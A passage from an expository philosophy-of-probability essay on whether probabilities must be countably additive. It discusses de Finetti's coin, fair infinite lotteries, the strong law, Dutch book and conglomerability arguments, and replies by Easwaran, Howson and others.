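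The coin example doesn't depend on how we fill these gaps, because it uses only the fact that each single number has probability zero. In one such lottery, every set of numbers has probability 0 or 1. It comes from a free ultrafilter, which sorts all sets of whole numbers into large and small. No finite set is large, any set that contains a large set is large, two large sets always have a large overlap, and for every set, either it or its complement is large. If large sets get probability 1 and small sets get 0, finite additivity holds, because two large sets can't be disjoint. This lottery also needs a choice principle, though a weaker one than the full axiom of choice.

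### De Finetti's coin

Suppose we draw a whole number N from the infinite lottery and use it to build a sequence of heads and tails. We flip a fair coin for each position before the Nth, put heads in the Nth, and put tails in every later one. If N is 4, the sequence might be HTTHTTTT….

We find the probability of an event by working out its probability for each value of N and averaging the results over the lottery. Any finite set of values of N has total probability zero, so it doesn't affect the average. If the event has the same probability for all values of N beyond some point, the average equals that probability.

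Take the event that the first three tosses are HHT.

| Value of N | First three tosses | Probability of HHT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | HTT | 0 |
| 2 | HHT or THT | 1/2 |
| 3 | two fair tosses, then heads | 0 |
| 4 or more | three fair tosses | 1/8 |

The first three rows have total probability zero, so HHT has probability 1/8, as it does for a fair coin. The same reasoning covers every finite-horizon event. If the first k tosses determine whether the event occurs, it has its fair-coin probability whenever N is greater than k, which happens with probability one.

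The last head always comes at toss N, so there are no heads after toss n exactly when N is at most n. For each n, this has probability zero, again as for a fair coin. But there are finitely many heads whatever the value of N, so the probability of finitely many heads is one.

Only the final addition in the direct proof for a fair coin fails. Each possible position of the last head still has probability zero, but together the positions have probability 1.

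De Finetti's coin is fair and its tosses are independent, since fairness concerns only single tosses and independence only finite sets of tosses, and the coin meets both conditions. Watching the tosses can't tell us whether they follow de Finetti's probability or the standard one. Suppose someone thinks the two equally likely. Both give any particular record of k tosses probability 1/2ᵏ, so by Bayes' rule the odds are still even after any finite number of tosses. Regazzini explains this by saying that the last head is immensely distant. N is always finite, but whatever number we name, N is almost surely larger.

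Regazzini also mentions a similar example from S. Ramakrishnan and William Sudderth's "A sequence of coin toss variables for which the strong law fails" (*American Mathematical Monthly*, 1988). If trial N is the only success, we get a probability like Vovk's, in which each trial almost surely fails but some trial almost surely succeeds.

### Other endings

The tosses after N don't have to be tails for the argument to work. Whatever they are, the finite-horizon probabilities stay the same, and de Finetti pointed out that the share of heads can then behave in almost any way in the long run. Regazzini works out two cases.

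In one variant, the share of heads never settles. After toss N come 1 tail, 4 heads, 18 tails, 96 heads, 600 tails and so on, and the m-th block has m × m! tosses. Each block is much longer than all the earlier blocks combined, so the share keeps swinging. Counting from toss N + 1, it is 100/119, or 84%, at the end of the block of 96 heads and 100/719, or 14%, at the end of the next block. Later swings bring it ever closer to 0 and 1. There are almost surely infinitely many heads, so finitely many heads has its usual probability of zero, but the strong law still fails with probability one.

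In the other case, the share of heads converges to a limit that can have any distribution we like. At toss N, we choose a number θ between 0 and 1 from that distribution, and from then on we toss a coin that lands heads with probability θ. The share of heads almost surely converges to θ, because the tosses up to N don't affect the limit. If θ is always 1/3, the limit is 1/3. If θ is uniform, the limit is as likely to lie between 0.9 and 1 as between 0.45 and 0.55. Whatever the distribution of θ, the probability of HHT in the first three tosses is 1/8.

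### Which probabilities the finite horizons settle

We can also mix the standard coin with de Finetti's. If we use de Finetti's with probability r and the standard one with probability 1 − r, the probability of getting only finitely many heads is r. So this probability can take any value from 0 to 1, even when the tosses are fair and independent.

Berti, Regazzini and Rigo state the general rule in *Modes of Convergence in the Coherent Framework*. Once the probabilities of the finite-horizon events are given, finite additivity allows an event to have any probability from a lower bound to an upper bound, inclusive. The lower bound is the supremum of the probabilities of the finite-horizon events that lie inside it, and the upper bound is the infimum of the probabilities of those that contain it.

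For some events, the upper and lower bounds coincide. Any single infinite sequence of tosses has an upper bound of 0, and "at least one head" has a lower bound of 1, so the finite-horizon values determine both probabilities without countable additivity.

The event that only finitely many heads occur is at the other extreme. Any finite record of tosses could be followed by nothing but tails or by infinitely many heads. So the only finite-horizon event that contains this event is the certain event, and the only one inside it is the impossible event, which gives an upper bound of 1 and a lower bound of 0. The same bounds hold for the event that the share of heads converges to one half. Without countable additivity, fairness and independence therefore allow each probability to be anything from 0 to 1. Adding countable additivity gives the standard values, 0 for finitely many heads and 1 for convergence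 to one half.

This freedom extends beyond coins. Brownian motion, the standard model of a continuous random path, has paths that are almost surely too jagged to have a slope anywhere. Regazzini cites a 1999 theorem by Lester Dubins that a finitely additive process can have the same probabilities as Brownian motion at every finite set of times and still have paths that are almost surely polynomials, which have a slope everywhere. Berti and his co-authors also answer de Finetti's original question about integrals. The integral of a random path can have any distribution, whatever the path's probabilities at finite sets of times.

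### What is left of the strong law

Cantelli's inequality still holds, because it concerns only finite stretches of tosses. Hoeffding's bound gives a probability of at least 99% that the share of heads from de Finetti's coin stays within 0.01 of one half from toss 69,100 to toss one million. The same is true up to toss 10¹⁰⁰, but the probability that the share stays within that range forever is zero. These results are consistent because toss N almost surely comes after the end of any finite stretch we choose.

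The weak law survives too, which appears to contradict the strong law's failure for the same coin. At any large toss number chosen in advance, the share of heads is very probably close to 1/2, so the share converges to 1/2 "in probability". Yet it converges to 0 along almost every infinite sequence of tosses. This couldn't happen under countable additivity, where almost sure convergence to a limit implies convergence in probability to the same limit. Michael Nielsen's *Essays on Learning and Induction* (2019) shows how the two can differ with a simpler example. Suppose N is drawn from the infinite lottery, and the n-th term of a sequence is 1 if N is greater than n and 0 otherwise. The terms eventually become 0 whatever N is, but for any given n, the n-th term equals 1 with probability one.

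De Finetti concluded that fair and independent tosses guarantee only Cantelli's version of the strong law, and that his contemporaries had been reading more into the law than that. He applied the same standard to his own work. In 1929 he had announced, before the mathematicians usually credited with the result, that a Brownian path almost surely has no slope anywhere. He now replaced this with the weaker claim that, for any fixed steepness and length of time, the probability is zero that the path stays within that steepness throughout any interval longer than that length. Regazzini records that he regretted the loss and said he would be happy to see a good argument for continuity. He and Fréchet discussed whether there is one in their exchange that year.

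### Recovering the law with a rule for endless events

Since the finite horizons leave the question open, one way to get the law back is to add a rule for events that have no finite horizon. Dubins and Leonard Savage developed such a rule in their 1965 book, *How to Gamble If You Must*. They describe a random process by a "strategy". Sudderth's *Some Finitely Additive Dynamic Programming* defines a strategy as a finitely additive probability for the first result, together with one for the next result after each possible finite history. For a fair coin, the strategy gives heads probability 1/2 after every history.

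The rule starts with open events. An event is open if, whenever it happens, some finite number of tosses confirms it, even if no single number is enough in every case. "At least one head" is an example. For coin tossing, the probability of an open event is the smallest number that is at least as large as the probability of every finite-horizon event inside it. The complement of an open event is called closed, and its probability is one minus that of the open event. Purves and Sudderth (1976), in *Some Finitely Additive Probability*, proved that these probabilities determine the probability of every other event in the usual σ-algebra. Each such event has a closed event inside it and an open event around it, and we can choose the two so that their probabilities are as close as we like.

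The event that only finitely many tosses are heads shows how the rule works. Let E be the event that, for some n ≥ 11, tosses n + 1 to 2n are all tails. E is open because, whenever it happens, a finite record of tosses confirms it. E contains every sequence with finitely many heads, since we can choose an n ≥ 11 beyond the last head.

For each n, the run of n tails has probability 1/2ⁿ, and 1/2¹¹ + 1/2¹² + … = 1/1,024. For any finite-horizon event F inside E, the compactness argument used to construct the standard probability shows that finitely many of the runs cover F. By finite additivity, F has probability at most 1/1,024. This is true of every such F, so by the rule E also has probability at most 1/1,024, and so does the event of finitely many heads. Starting from a larger number than 11 makes the bound as small as we like, so the probability of finitely many heads is zero.

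De Finetti's coin breaks the rule at E because every finite-horizon event inside E has probability at most 1/1,024, while E itself has probability one.

Without the axiom, the rule doesn't achieve much for a coin, because it gives exactly the standard probability. Purves and Sudderth show that their extension agrees with the usual one whenever the step-by-step probabilities are countably additive, as they must be when each toss has only two possible results. Someone who doubts countable additivity could doubt the rule on the same grounds, since it also gives an endless event no probability beyond what its finite-horizon parts supply.

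The real gain is in experiments where each trial has infinitely many possible results, such as repeated draws from the infinite lottery. The resulting probability is only finitely additive, but many classical theorems still hold. Gangopadhyay and Rao (1999), in *Completeness of L1 Spaces over Finitely Additive Probabilities*, credit the strong law in this setting to Purves and Sudderth and to Robert Chen, and list versions of the central limit theorem and several other results. At least one theorem, the Hewitt–Savage zero–one law, needs modification. Chen (1976), in *A finitely additive version of Kolmogorov's law of the iterated logarithm*, treats a refinement of the strong law. For a fair coin, this refinement puts the largest recurring gaps between the numbers of heads and tails at about √(2n ln ln n) after n tosses, or roughly 2,290 after a million.

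These results depend on the order of the trials. Suppose we draw two numbers from the infinite lottery, one after the other. Whatever the first number is, the second almost surely exceeds it, so the strategy gives "the second is larger" probability one. If we drew the second number first, the same event would have probability zero.

The rule excludes de Finetti's coin only if the histories consist of tosses alone. If the lottery counts as the first trial, the strategy draws N, and every later history includes its value. After toss N, the probability of heads is 0 instead of 1/2, so the tosses aren't independent given the history and the strong law for independent trials doesn't apply to them. The probability of only finitely many heads is again one.

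### Learning from the tosses

Nielsen studies a different theorem that usually relies on countable additivity. Suppose a person updates their credences about an endless sequence of tosses after each toss. Under countable additivity, their credence in any event almost surely converges to 1 if the event happens and to 0 if it doesn't.

Nielsen asks when this remains true under finite additivity, assuming that every finite record starts with positive probability. He finds that convergence in probability holds exactly when finite-horizon events approximate all other events. That is, for every event A and every positive tolerance, there is a finite-horizon event C such that the probability that exactly one of A and C happens is below the tolerance.

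An even mixture of the standard coin and de Finetti's fails this condition badly. Let A be the event that finitely many heads occur, and let C be any finite-horizon event, with fair-coin probability c. If the coin is the standard one, A almost surely doesn't happen, so exactly one of A and C happens with probability c. If the coin is de Finetti's, A does happen, so exactly one of them happens with probability 1 − c. The average is 1/2 whatever C is, so the credence in A stays at 1/2 after every toss, whether or not A happens.

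Some philosophers would call this an advantage. Gordon Belot has argued that the convergence theorem requires Bayesians to be immodestly certain that they will find the truth, and in 2016 Adam Elga replied that Bayesians who give up countable additivity can doubt that they will. Nielsen's theorem identifies which of these Bayesians can have that doubt, at least for convergence in probability.

But approximation by finite-horizon events isn't enough for almost sure convergence. Nielsen's proof uses a mixture like the following. With probability 1/2 the coin is fair, and with probability 1/2 a device produces a single head, at toss N, and tails everywhere else. This time N comes from the lottery in which every set has probability 0 or 1. The credence that there will be exactly one head starts at 1/2 and rises to 1,024/1,025 after ten tails. Because the device had probability zero of producing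 its head at any particular toss, the credence drops to 0 as soon as a head appears, and it stays there even if every later toss is tails. So with probability 1/2 there is exactly one head and the credence in that fact converges to 0. Convergence in probability still holds, because by any toss fixed in advance the device almost surely hasn't produced its head yet.

Nielsen also shows how much countable additivity would be enough to prevent this. He considers a stronger requirement, almost uniform convergence, under which the credences converge at a common rate on all sequences outside an event of arbitrarily small probability. Besides approximation, it requires countable additivity only for the events "the credence in A first rises above δ at toss n" (n = 1, 2, 3, …), for each event A and threshold δ. In the mixture, let A be the event that the number of heads is not exactly one, and δ be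 1/2. The credence in A first rises above 1/2 when the first head appears. The probabilities that this happens at toss 1, 2, 3 and so on are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, …, which add up to 1/2, but the probability that a head appears at some point is 1.

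## Should probabilities have to be countably additive?

De Finetti's coin meets every condition on finite sets of tosses, so ruling it out requires an argument for countable additivity itself. Kolmogorov called the axiom expedient and gave no further argument for it. Some later arguments concern chance (probability as a feature of the world), and others concern credence (a person's degree of belief).

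### The letters of 1930

Fréchet objected to de Finetti's examples in the year they appeared, and the two debated them in four short open letters. According to Regazzini, they agreed that countable additivity doesn't follow from finite additivity. But Fréchet wanted probability theory to follow the theory of length, where mathematicians had kept countable additivity and accepted that some sets have no length. He suggested that some events, including those in de Finetti's examples, similarly have no probability.

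De Finetti replied that "probability" already has a meaning, so mathematicians aren't free to choose its properties by convention. Suppose that each event on an endless list has probability zero and is therefore practically impossible. Is it also practically impossible that at least one of them happens? He thought this question had a true answer, which somebody would have to prove from an account of what probability is.

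He also argued that leaving awkward sets without a probability wouldn't help. If we draw a whole number n from the infinite lottery and mark the point 1/n, the point lies above 0 and no higher than 1. We can cut that stretch into the intervals from 1/2 to 1, from 1/3 to 1/2, from 1/4 to 1/3 and so on, each including its upper end but not its lower end. Each interval contains only one point the lottery can produce, so it has probability zero, yet together the intervals have probability one. Countable additivity therefore fails even for intervals, the last sets anyone would want to leave without a probability.

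Fréchet also argued from frequencies. However many possible results an experiment has, their frequencies in the first n trials add up to 1. If frequencies are measurements of probabilities, he said, the probabilities must add up to 1 as well. De Finetti pointed out that this argument exchanges a limit and an infinite sum. If trial 1 gives result 1, trial 2 gives result 2, and so on, the frequencies add up to 1 at every stage, but each tends to 0.

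Fréchet answered privately that he hadn't meant limits in the mathematical sense, so de Finetti found an example without limits. We draw N from the infinite lottery, then draw repeatedly from a finite lottery with tickets 1 to N, putting the ticket back each time. For any number of draws fixed in advance, N is almost surely so large that no ticket comes up twice. After a million draws, every ticket's frequency is almost surely either zero or one in a million. Each of the N tickets would settle at a frequency of 1/N if the draws went on long enough, but no number of draws fixed in advance is large enough for this to happen.

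Limiting frequencies can violate countable additivity. If every trial gives a new result, each result has a limiting frequency of 0, but the set of all these results has a limiting frequency of 1. A person can coherently expect frequencies to behave this way, so frequencies don't prove that credences must be countably additive. They don't prove it for chances either, because anyone who defines chances as limiting frequencies has to accept that chances can violate countable additivity too.

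### The lottery that the axiom excludes

De Finetti's main objection to countable additivity concerned the infinite lottery. If a probability over the whole numbers is countably additive, the sums P(1) + P(2) + … approach 1, so some finite set of numbers has at least 99% of the probability. A person with no reason to favour any number would therefore have to favour some finite group over all the rest put together. Howson (2024), in *Beyond finite additivity*, reports de Finetti's view that a purely formal axiom shouldn't force anyone into such a bias. Everybody allows a fair draw from finitely many tickets and a uniform distribution over an interval, so it seems arbitrary to rule out this case in between. Leonard Savage, who derived credences from a person's preferences, took the same side. *On rereading Savage* (2021) quotes him as knowing "of no argument leading to the requirement of countable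 additivity".

Howson changed his mind about the fair infinite lottery. In *Finite additivity, another lottery paradox and conditionalisation* (2014), he called de Finetti's reasons for rejecting countable additivity compelling. Ten years later he saw no reason to regret giving up the lottery, because whichever number you pick, the winning number is greater with probability one. He and Peter Urbach had already argued in 1993 that any real process for selecting a whole number would favour the small ones. Their argument is a good reason to doubt that any device gives every whole number an equal chance, but a weaker reason against having equal credences, since a person may have no idea how somebody else chose a number.

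DiBella (2022), in *Fair Infinite Lotteries, Qualitative Probability, and Regularity*, argues that the uniform distribution over an interval also faces these problems, despite being countably additive, if we compare events directly without using numbers. The comparative counterpart of countable additivity is monotone continuity. Suppose that each event in the sequence A₁, A₂, A₃, … contains the one before it, and that B is at least as probable as every event in the sequence. Monotone continuity then requires B to be at least as probable as their union.

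DiBella's general proof covers every fair infinite lottery, including endless coin tossing with all sequences equally probable. Let Aₙ be the event that the coin lands heads exactly once, somewhere in the first n tosses, and let B be the event that it lands heads exactly once, but not on the first toss.

1. Aₙ contains n sequences. B contains the n sequences whose only head comes at one of the tosses 2 to n + 1, and others besides. So B is at least as probable as Aₙ, whatever n is.
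2. By monotone continuity, B is at least as probable as the union of all the Aₙ, which is the event "exactly one head".
3. But "exactly one head" consists of B and one further sequence, with a head on the first toss and tails ever after. If B is at least as probable as B plus that sequence, the impossible event is at least as probable as the sequence.

The last line is a contradiction only if we also accept what DiBella calls weak regularity, the principle that no impossible event is at least as probable as a possible one. A defender of the standard theory can reject this principle and compare events by their ordinary numerical probabilities. Every null event is then exactly as probable as the impossible event, and monotone continuity holds.

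DiBella defends weak regularity for credence by counting a claim as possible for you if you aren't required to be certain that it is false. Suppose you should be at least as confident in an impossible claim as in a possible one. Then you should be at least as confident that the possible claim is false as that the impossible one is. You should be certain that the impossible claim is false, so you should be certain that the possible one is false too, which means that it wasn't possible after all. DiBella doesn't extend the argument to chance. For credence, it is a problem for anyone who rejects the infinite lottery for violating countable additivity but thinks that a possible sequence deserves more confidence than a contradiction, because they have the same ground for rejecting the fair coin.

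### Betting on the last head

De Finetti based his theory on betting. He treated a person's credences as the prices at which they would buy or sell bets, and called the prices coherent if no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. For a collection of events closed under "not" and "or", coherence amounts to finite additivity. But an infinite set of bets can guarantee a loss for someone who believes in de Finetti's coin.

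This bettor gives probability zero to the last head coming at toss n, so a ticket that pays £1 if it does is worth nothing to them, and giving it away seems fair. They give away one such ticket for every n, and another that pays £1 if there are no heads. They are also certain that there will be only finitely many heads, so they pay £1 for a ticket that pays £1 in that case.

| What the coin does | Tickets given away | Ticket bought for £1 | Total |
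|---|---|---|---|
| Finitely many heads | one pays out: −£1 | returns the price: £0 | −£1 |
| Infinitely many heads | none pays out: £0 | worthless: −£1 | −£1 |

No finite set of these bets guarantees a loss. If the bettor gives away only the tickets for the first million tosses, the last head may come later, in which case the bettor breaks even.

De Finetti thought the infinite version of the betting argument begged the question. Betting arguments assume that a combination of fair bets is itself fair. He admitted that this is never strictly true, since people dislike risk, but he considered it a good approximation for small sums. The arguments for finite additivity and the multiplication rule combine at most three bets. Assuming that the approximation still holds for infinitely many bets amounts to assuming something very like countable additivity.

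A second difficulty is that the argument would also rule out the standard probability for a fair coin. Someone who holds that probability gives every sequence probability zero, so they should be willing to give away a £1 ticket on each one. The coin will produce some sequence, and they will lose £1. *Finite Additivity, Complete Additivity, and the Comparative Principle* (Seidenfeld, Kadane and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with a random number between 0 and 1. To be safe from every infinite set of fair bets, a probability has to be completely additive, which means that the union of any collection of null events, however large, is null.

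In *Why Countable Additivity?* (2013), Easwaran avoids this result by supposing that people accept only bets that are strictly favourable to them, a small change he credits to Brian Skyrms. Giving away a ticket on a possible event is not favourable, since it might cost £1 and can't earn anything. So the believer in de Finetti's coin sells the ticket on no heads for 10p, the ticket on a last head at toss 1 for 5p, the next for 2.5p, and so on, and pays only 90p for the ticket on finitely many heads. By their own credences, they expect to profit from every transaction. But the sales bring in 20p altogether, and they lose 70p whatever happens.

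The same change protects the holder of the standard probability. Suppose they sell a ticket on every sequence, each at some positive price. If only finitely many tickets cost £1 or more, only finitely many cost 50p or more, and so on, we could arrange all the tickets in a list. But there are uncountably many tickets, so no such list exists, and infinitely many tickets must cost more than some fixed positive amount. The seller therefore collects infinitely much money, which more than covers the £1 payout. Easwaran thus obtains an argument for countable additivity but not for additivity over uncountable collections. He requires that only a finite sum changes hands in the buying and selling. Vann McGee showed in 1999 that without some such limit, a clever opponent can ruin anyone who gives positive probability to infinitely many possibilities.

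Seidenfeld and colleagues don't see why a person should have to accept infinitely many favourable bets but not infinitely many fair ones. They can also use favourable bets alone to ruin someone who holds the standard probability. Their method uses bets that are void unless some condition holds, and it works because conditional and unconditional probabilities can conflict.

### Conglomerability

A partition divides all possible outcomes into mutually exclusive cells. A probability is conglomerable in a partition if the probability of every event lies within the range of its conditional probabilities given the cells. For example, if rain is at least 90% likely whichever way the wind blows, it should be at least 90% likely before anyone checks the wind. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) treats conglomerability as a minimal requirement for making predictions as information comes in.

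Fair infinite lotteries violate conglomerability. Suppose Ann and Ben each receive a number from separate, independent lotteries, and the larger number wins a prize. As with two successive draws, whichever number we take as given, the other almost surely exceeds it. So the probability that Ben wins is one given Ann's number and zero given his own. Conglomerability in the partition by Ann's number therefore requires the probability that Ben wins to be one, while conglomerability in the partition by Ben's number requires it to be zero, so any probability we choose violates at least one of these requirements. Each of them would pay to swap numbers after looking at their own, and each knows this before looking.

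The same problem can arise when every cell has positive probability, so it doesn't depend on conditioning on cells of probability zero, as this example does. Howson discusses such a case, due to Dubins, in which a fair coin decides which of two lotteries produces a number. One is the infinite lottery. The other, which Easwaran calls the St Petersburg lottery, gives the number n probability 1/2ⁿ, like the number of tosses a fair coin takes to land heads. The probability of seeing a 3, for example, is half of 0 plus half of 1/8, or 1/16. All of that comes from the St Petersburg lottery, so by Bayes' rule anyone who sees a 3 should be certain that the St Petersburg lottery produced it. The same is true of every other number. You therefore start out giving each lottery probability 1/2, even though you know that whatever number you see will make you certain it came from the St Petersburg lottery.

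De Finetti accepted this. He wrote that such results are "called paradoxical only until we become accustomed to them". He also observed that we can bet well in Dubins's example if we ignore the conditional probabilities. We can set a cut-off, such as 10, and bet on the St Petersburg lottery if the number is at most 10 and on the infinite lottery otherwise. This rule picks the right lottery with probability 1 − 1/2¹¹, and a higher cut-off does better. Following the conditional probabilities means always betting on the St Petersburg lottery, which is right only half the time. Howson objects that the cut-off does not remove the conflict, because a person still believes one thing now and knows that they will believe another, whatever they learn.

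An opponent can use the conflict to guarantee that the undecided bettor loses money. The bettor values a £1 ticket on the infinite lottery at 50p, so they pay 49p for it. For each number n, they also agree to pay 99p for a £1 ticket on the St Petersburg lottery, with the deal called off unless n comes up, because they value that ticket at £1 given n. Only one number comes up, so exactly one of these deals takes effect, and the bettor pays £1.48 in total. Exactly one of the two tickets then pays £1, so the bettor loses 48p.

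Countable additivity prevents this for any countable partition. If the cells are h₁, h₂, h₃, … and all have positive probability, then

P(E) = P(E given h₁)P(h₁) + P(E given h₂)P(h₂) + …,

which is a weighted average of the conditional probabilities and can't lie outside their range. In Dubins's example the weights are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to only 1/2. The missing half belongs entirely to the infinite lottery. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane showed in 1984 that this is typical. Every merely finitely additive probability that takes infinitely many values fails conglomerability in some countable partition.

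But the same three authors proved in 2017 that a countably additive probability also fails, in some uncountable partition, unless it is completely additive. The standard coin is not completely additive, so an opponent can ruin its holder with one unconditional bet and a called-off bet for each cell. Easwaran's restriction doesn't help here. Each bet is strictly favourable, but only one of the called-off bets takes effect, so the small profits don't add up to an infinite sum.

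This answer depends on how we define probabilities conditional on null events, because most cells of an uncountable partition are null. The 2017 theorem uses Dubins's theory, which defines these conditional probabilities for every possible condition. Easwaran prefers Kolmogorov's theory, in which they come from a formula that averages over the whole partition. Seidenfeld and colleagues object that Kolmogorov's theory presupposes countable additivity, so it can't help us decide whether to accept countable additivity.

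All these arguments concern credence, because a chance doesn't commit anyone to a bet. They show that giving up countable additivity leads to conflicts between present and future opinion, even from ordinary observations with positive probability, though they don't show that accepting the axiom removes every such conflict.

### Comparing lotteries ticket by ticket

Easwaran has another argument, which doesn't involve bets and which he applies to chance as well as credence. According to his comparative principle, one probability function can't make every cell of a partition strictly more probable than another function does. He adapted the principle from an argument by Alexander Pruss about lotteries. If two lotteries have the same tickets and one winner each, it would be absurd for every ticket-holder to have a better chance in the second. It would be equally odd for evidence to make every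 hypothesis in a set of rivals more probable.

The infinite lottery violates the principle because every number n has probability zero in it but probability 1/2ⁿ in the St Petersburg lottery, so every ticket-holder would prefer the St Petersburg lottery. The same argument applies to any failure of countable additivity. If the probabilities of the cells of a countable partition add up to 0.8, we can add 0.1 to the first, 0.05 to the second, 0.025 to the third and so on, making every cell more probable. It is impossible to raise every cell's probability in this way if the probabilities already add up to 1.

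As Easwaran intends, his principle does not require additivity over uncountable partitions. At most ten mutually exclusive events can have a probability of 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can have 1/100 or more, and so on, so only countably many cells of a partition can have positive probability. No probability function can therefore improve on another in every cell of an uncountable partition, so the principle does not rule out the fair coin.

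Defenders of the infinite lottery can answer that comparing single tickets is misleading. A syndicate that holds every ticket above 10 wins the infinite lottery with probability one but the St Petersburg lottery with probability only 1/1,024, even though each of its tickets has a better chance in the St Petersburg lottery. Easwaran instead regards this as a further absurdity in the infinite lottery.

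Stewart and Nielsen (2021), in *Conglomerability, Disintegrability, and the Comparative Principle*, explain why the debate gets stuck here. They prove that, for a countable partition whose cells all have positive probability, the comparative principle is equivalent to the weighted-average formula for P(E), which is strictly stronger than conglomerability. People who reject countable additivity already accept failures of conglomerability, so they have no reason to grant an even stronger premise. Stewart and Nielsen add that these people can still object that stopping at countable additivity is arbitrary. Seidenfeld and colleagues point out that the formula and the principle are not equivalent over an uncountable partition. If E is the certain event, the principle holds automatically, but the formula requires the probabilities of the cells to add up to 1, which they don't when each cell is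 a single sequence of coin tosses.

Seidenfeld and colleagues make three criticisms of the principle. The first concerns comparisons that rank possible null events above impossible ones, which Easwaran wants to allow. Their example can be adapted to coin tossing. Suppose one coin always lands heads on the first toss and another always lands tails, and that all later tosses of both coins are fair and independent. For every endless sequence s, form a cell from three sequences: H followed by s, TH followed by s, and TT followed by s. These cells contain every sequence exactly once. The first coin can produce only one member of each cell, and the second can produce two. If all possible single sequences are equally probable, and more probable than an impossible event, then every cell is more probable with the second coin. The principle therefore excludes at least one of the coins, though both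 are unremarkable, and swapping H and T in the cells reverses the comparison. If such fine comparisons are allowed, the principle permits only completely additive probabilities.

Their next objection is that sometimes no probability satisfies the principle. Consider the sentences that we can build from "toss 1 is heads", "toss 2 is heads" and so on with "and", "or" and "not". Each sentence has finite length, so it describes a finite-horizon event. Divide the tosses into blocks of 10, 20, 30 and so on, and let Bⱼ be the event that block j is the first to contain nothing but heads. For a fair coin, the probabilities of these events add up to at most

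1/2¹⁰ + 1/2²⁰ + 1/2³⁰ + … = 1/1,023.

But any finite record of tosses could be followed by a block of heads, so every consistent sentence is compatible with some Bⱼ. The events Bⱼ therefore exhaust the possibilities these sentences can express, and their probabilities ought to add up to 1. Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that every probability on these sentences violates this requirement, and that we can make the total as small as we like by choosing suitable blocks.

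This objection is serious for someone who gives credences only to sentences of finite length, but not for the standard model of coin tossing, where the outcomes are infinite sequences. The sequence of all tails belongs to no Bⱼ, so these events don't exhaust the possibilities and their probabilities don't have to add up to 1.

The third objection is that countable additivity turns into complete additivity if too many sets have probabilities. Suppose the continuum hypothesis holds, so that no infinite size lies between that of the whole numbers and that of the set of all sequences. Stanisław Ulam showed in 1930 how to arrange sets of sequences in an array with countably many rows and uncountably many columns. The sets in any row are mutually exclusive, and the sets in any column together contain all but countably many sequences. If every single sequence has probability zero, the sets in each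 column together have probability one, so at least one of them has positive probability. Since there are only countably many rows, some row must contain uncountably many of these positive-probability sets. That is impossible, because only countably many mutually exclusive events can have positive probability. A countably additive probability defined on all these sets must therefore concentrate on countably many sequences, whereas a finitely additive one needn't. The usual class of events for coin tossing doesn't contain all the sets in Ulam's array, so this objection again doesn't apply to the fair coin, but only because some sets have no probability, as Fréchet proposed.

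### A weaker rule

Howson thinks we can do without most of the axiom. He proposes that if each event on a countably infinite list has probability one, the event that they all happen should have probability one too. Equivalently, a countable union of null events should be null. He argues that certainty should carry over from premises to whatever they logically imply. Finite additivity guarantees this for finitely many premises, and also for infinitely many premises in first-order logic, where every conclusion follows from finitely many of them. But probability theory uses events built from infinitely many "and"s and "or"s, and for these the guarantee requires the additional rule.

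Under Howson's rule, if each of countably many claims has probability one, then the claims are all true together with probability one. This excludes the infinite lottery, in which "1 doesn't win", "2 doesn't win" and so on each have probability one but can't all be true. The rule also removes Dubins's paradox. For each n, the claim "if the number is n, it didn't come from the infinite lottery" has probability one. By the rule, these claims are all true together with probability one, so the infinite lottery must have had probability zero from the start.

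For coin tossing, the direct proof that getting only finitely many heads has probability zero needs only Howson's rule for its last step, which combines countably many null events into one. So someone who accepts the rule has to give this event probability zero, even if they don't accept the rest of the axiom.

The strong law needs more than Howson's rule. For a counterexample, we can start from the fair coin's finite-horizon probabilities and treat two events as the same if they differ only by a meager set. This doesn't change any of the coin's probabilities, because the only meager finite-horizon event is the impossible one. De Finetti's extension theorem then gives probabilities to the remaining events. Meager events get probability zero. Any other event in the usual class contains, apart from a meager set, all the sequences with some finite beginning, so its probability is positive. The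 null events are therefore exactly the meager ones, and since a countable union of meager sets is meager, this probability satisfies Howson's rule. But the sequences that satisfy the strong law form a meager set, so the law holds with probability zero. Also, almost surely, some block in the earlier example consists entirely of heads, although the separate probabilities add up to at most 1/1,023.

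Howson's rule also raises the old question of where to stop. If infinite deduction should preserve certainty, why shouldn't deduction from uncountably many premises? He answers that this would rule out continuous distributions and end mathematical probability as we know it. That is true, but it is an argument from consequences, which the appeal to logic was supposed to make unnecessary. He is confident of the weaker rule and leaves countable additivity open.

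### Idealized believers and real chances

Some opponents of countable additivity reject Dutch book arguments that use infinitely many bets, because nobody can place that many. But theories of credence already assume a person who sees every logical consequence of their beliefs, which nobody does either, so it seems arbitrary to allow that idealization and refuse the other. This reply doesn't address de Finetti's objection that infinitely many fair bets may not add up to a fair one. It also leaves open how far the idealization extends, since a person who can bet on every whole number can perhaps bet on every sequence too.

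Savage's position also involves an idealization. He wanted credences to cover every set of states of the world, and he cited Ulam's theorem as a reason to settle for finite additivity. A natural reply is that we should assume only idealizations we can make sense of. We have some idea of what it would be like to draw every logical consequence, because we can draw a few and imagine continuing. We have no comparable idea of what it would be like to hold an opinion about a set that exists only by the axiom of choice. Li also argues for leaving such sets without a credence, and Savage granted that his theory would work with a more restricted class of events. The reply allows credences to be countably additive but doesn't show that they must be.

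*Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (2023) derives finitely additive credences from a person's preferences. It treats countable additivity as optional, obtaining it by adding one more axiom about preferences. The main reason to want countable additivity is a group of theorems under which people with different initial credences come to agree as they share more evidence. Howson thinks that citing these theorems as evidence for the axiom begs the question, since someone who doubts the axiom will also doubt that such agreement is assured.

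The case for requiring chances to be countably additive rests mostly on scientific practice. *Chance and the Continuum Hypothesis* (2021) points out that scientists routinely use integration theory and the laws of large numbers, which rely on countable additivity, and that most of the sceptics' arguments concern credence. It also explains why a failure of the axiom for credence needn't carry over to chance, even for someone who sets their credences by what they know of the chances. For example, if a machine works like de Finetti's coin, except that its maker has secretly fixed N, the position of the last head, then the machine's chances are countably additive whatever N is. But a person who regards every N as equally likely will still have de Finetti's probability as their credence, and will be certain that heads comes up only finitely many times.

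## Can an event of probability zero happen?

Anyone who accepts countable additivity must assign probability zero to getting only finitely many heads. Whether this could still happen depends partly on what "could" means, and people in the debate use the word in several senses.

### What "possible" can mean

In the mathematical sense, an event is possible if it contains at least one outcome of the model. Velleman (2009) starts from this idea in answering a reader who wanted to tell possible null events from impossible ones. The event "finitely many heads" is possible because it contains the sequence of all tails, while "the first toss is both heads and tails" is impossible because it contains no outcomes.

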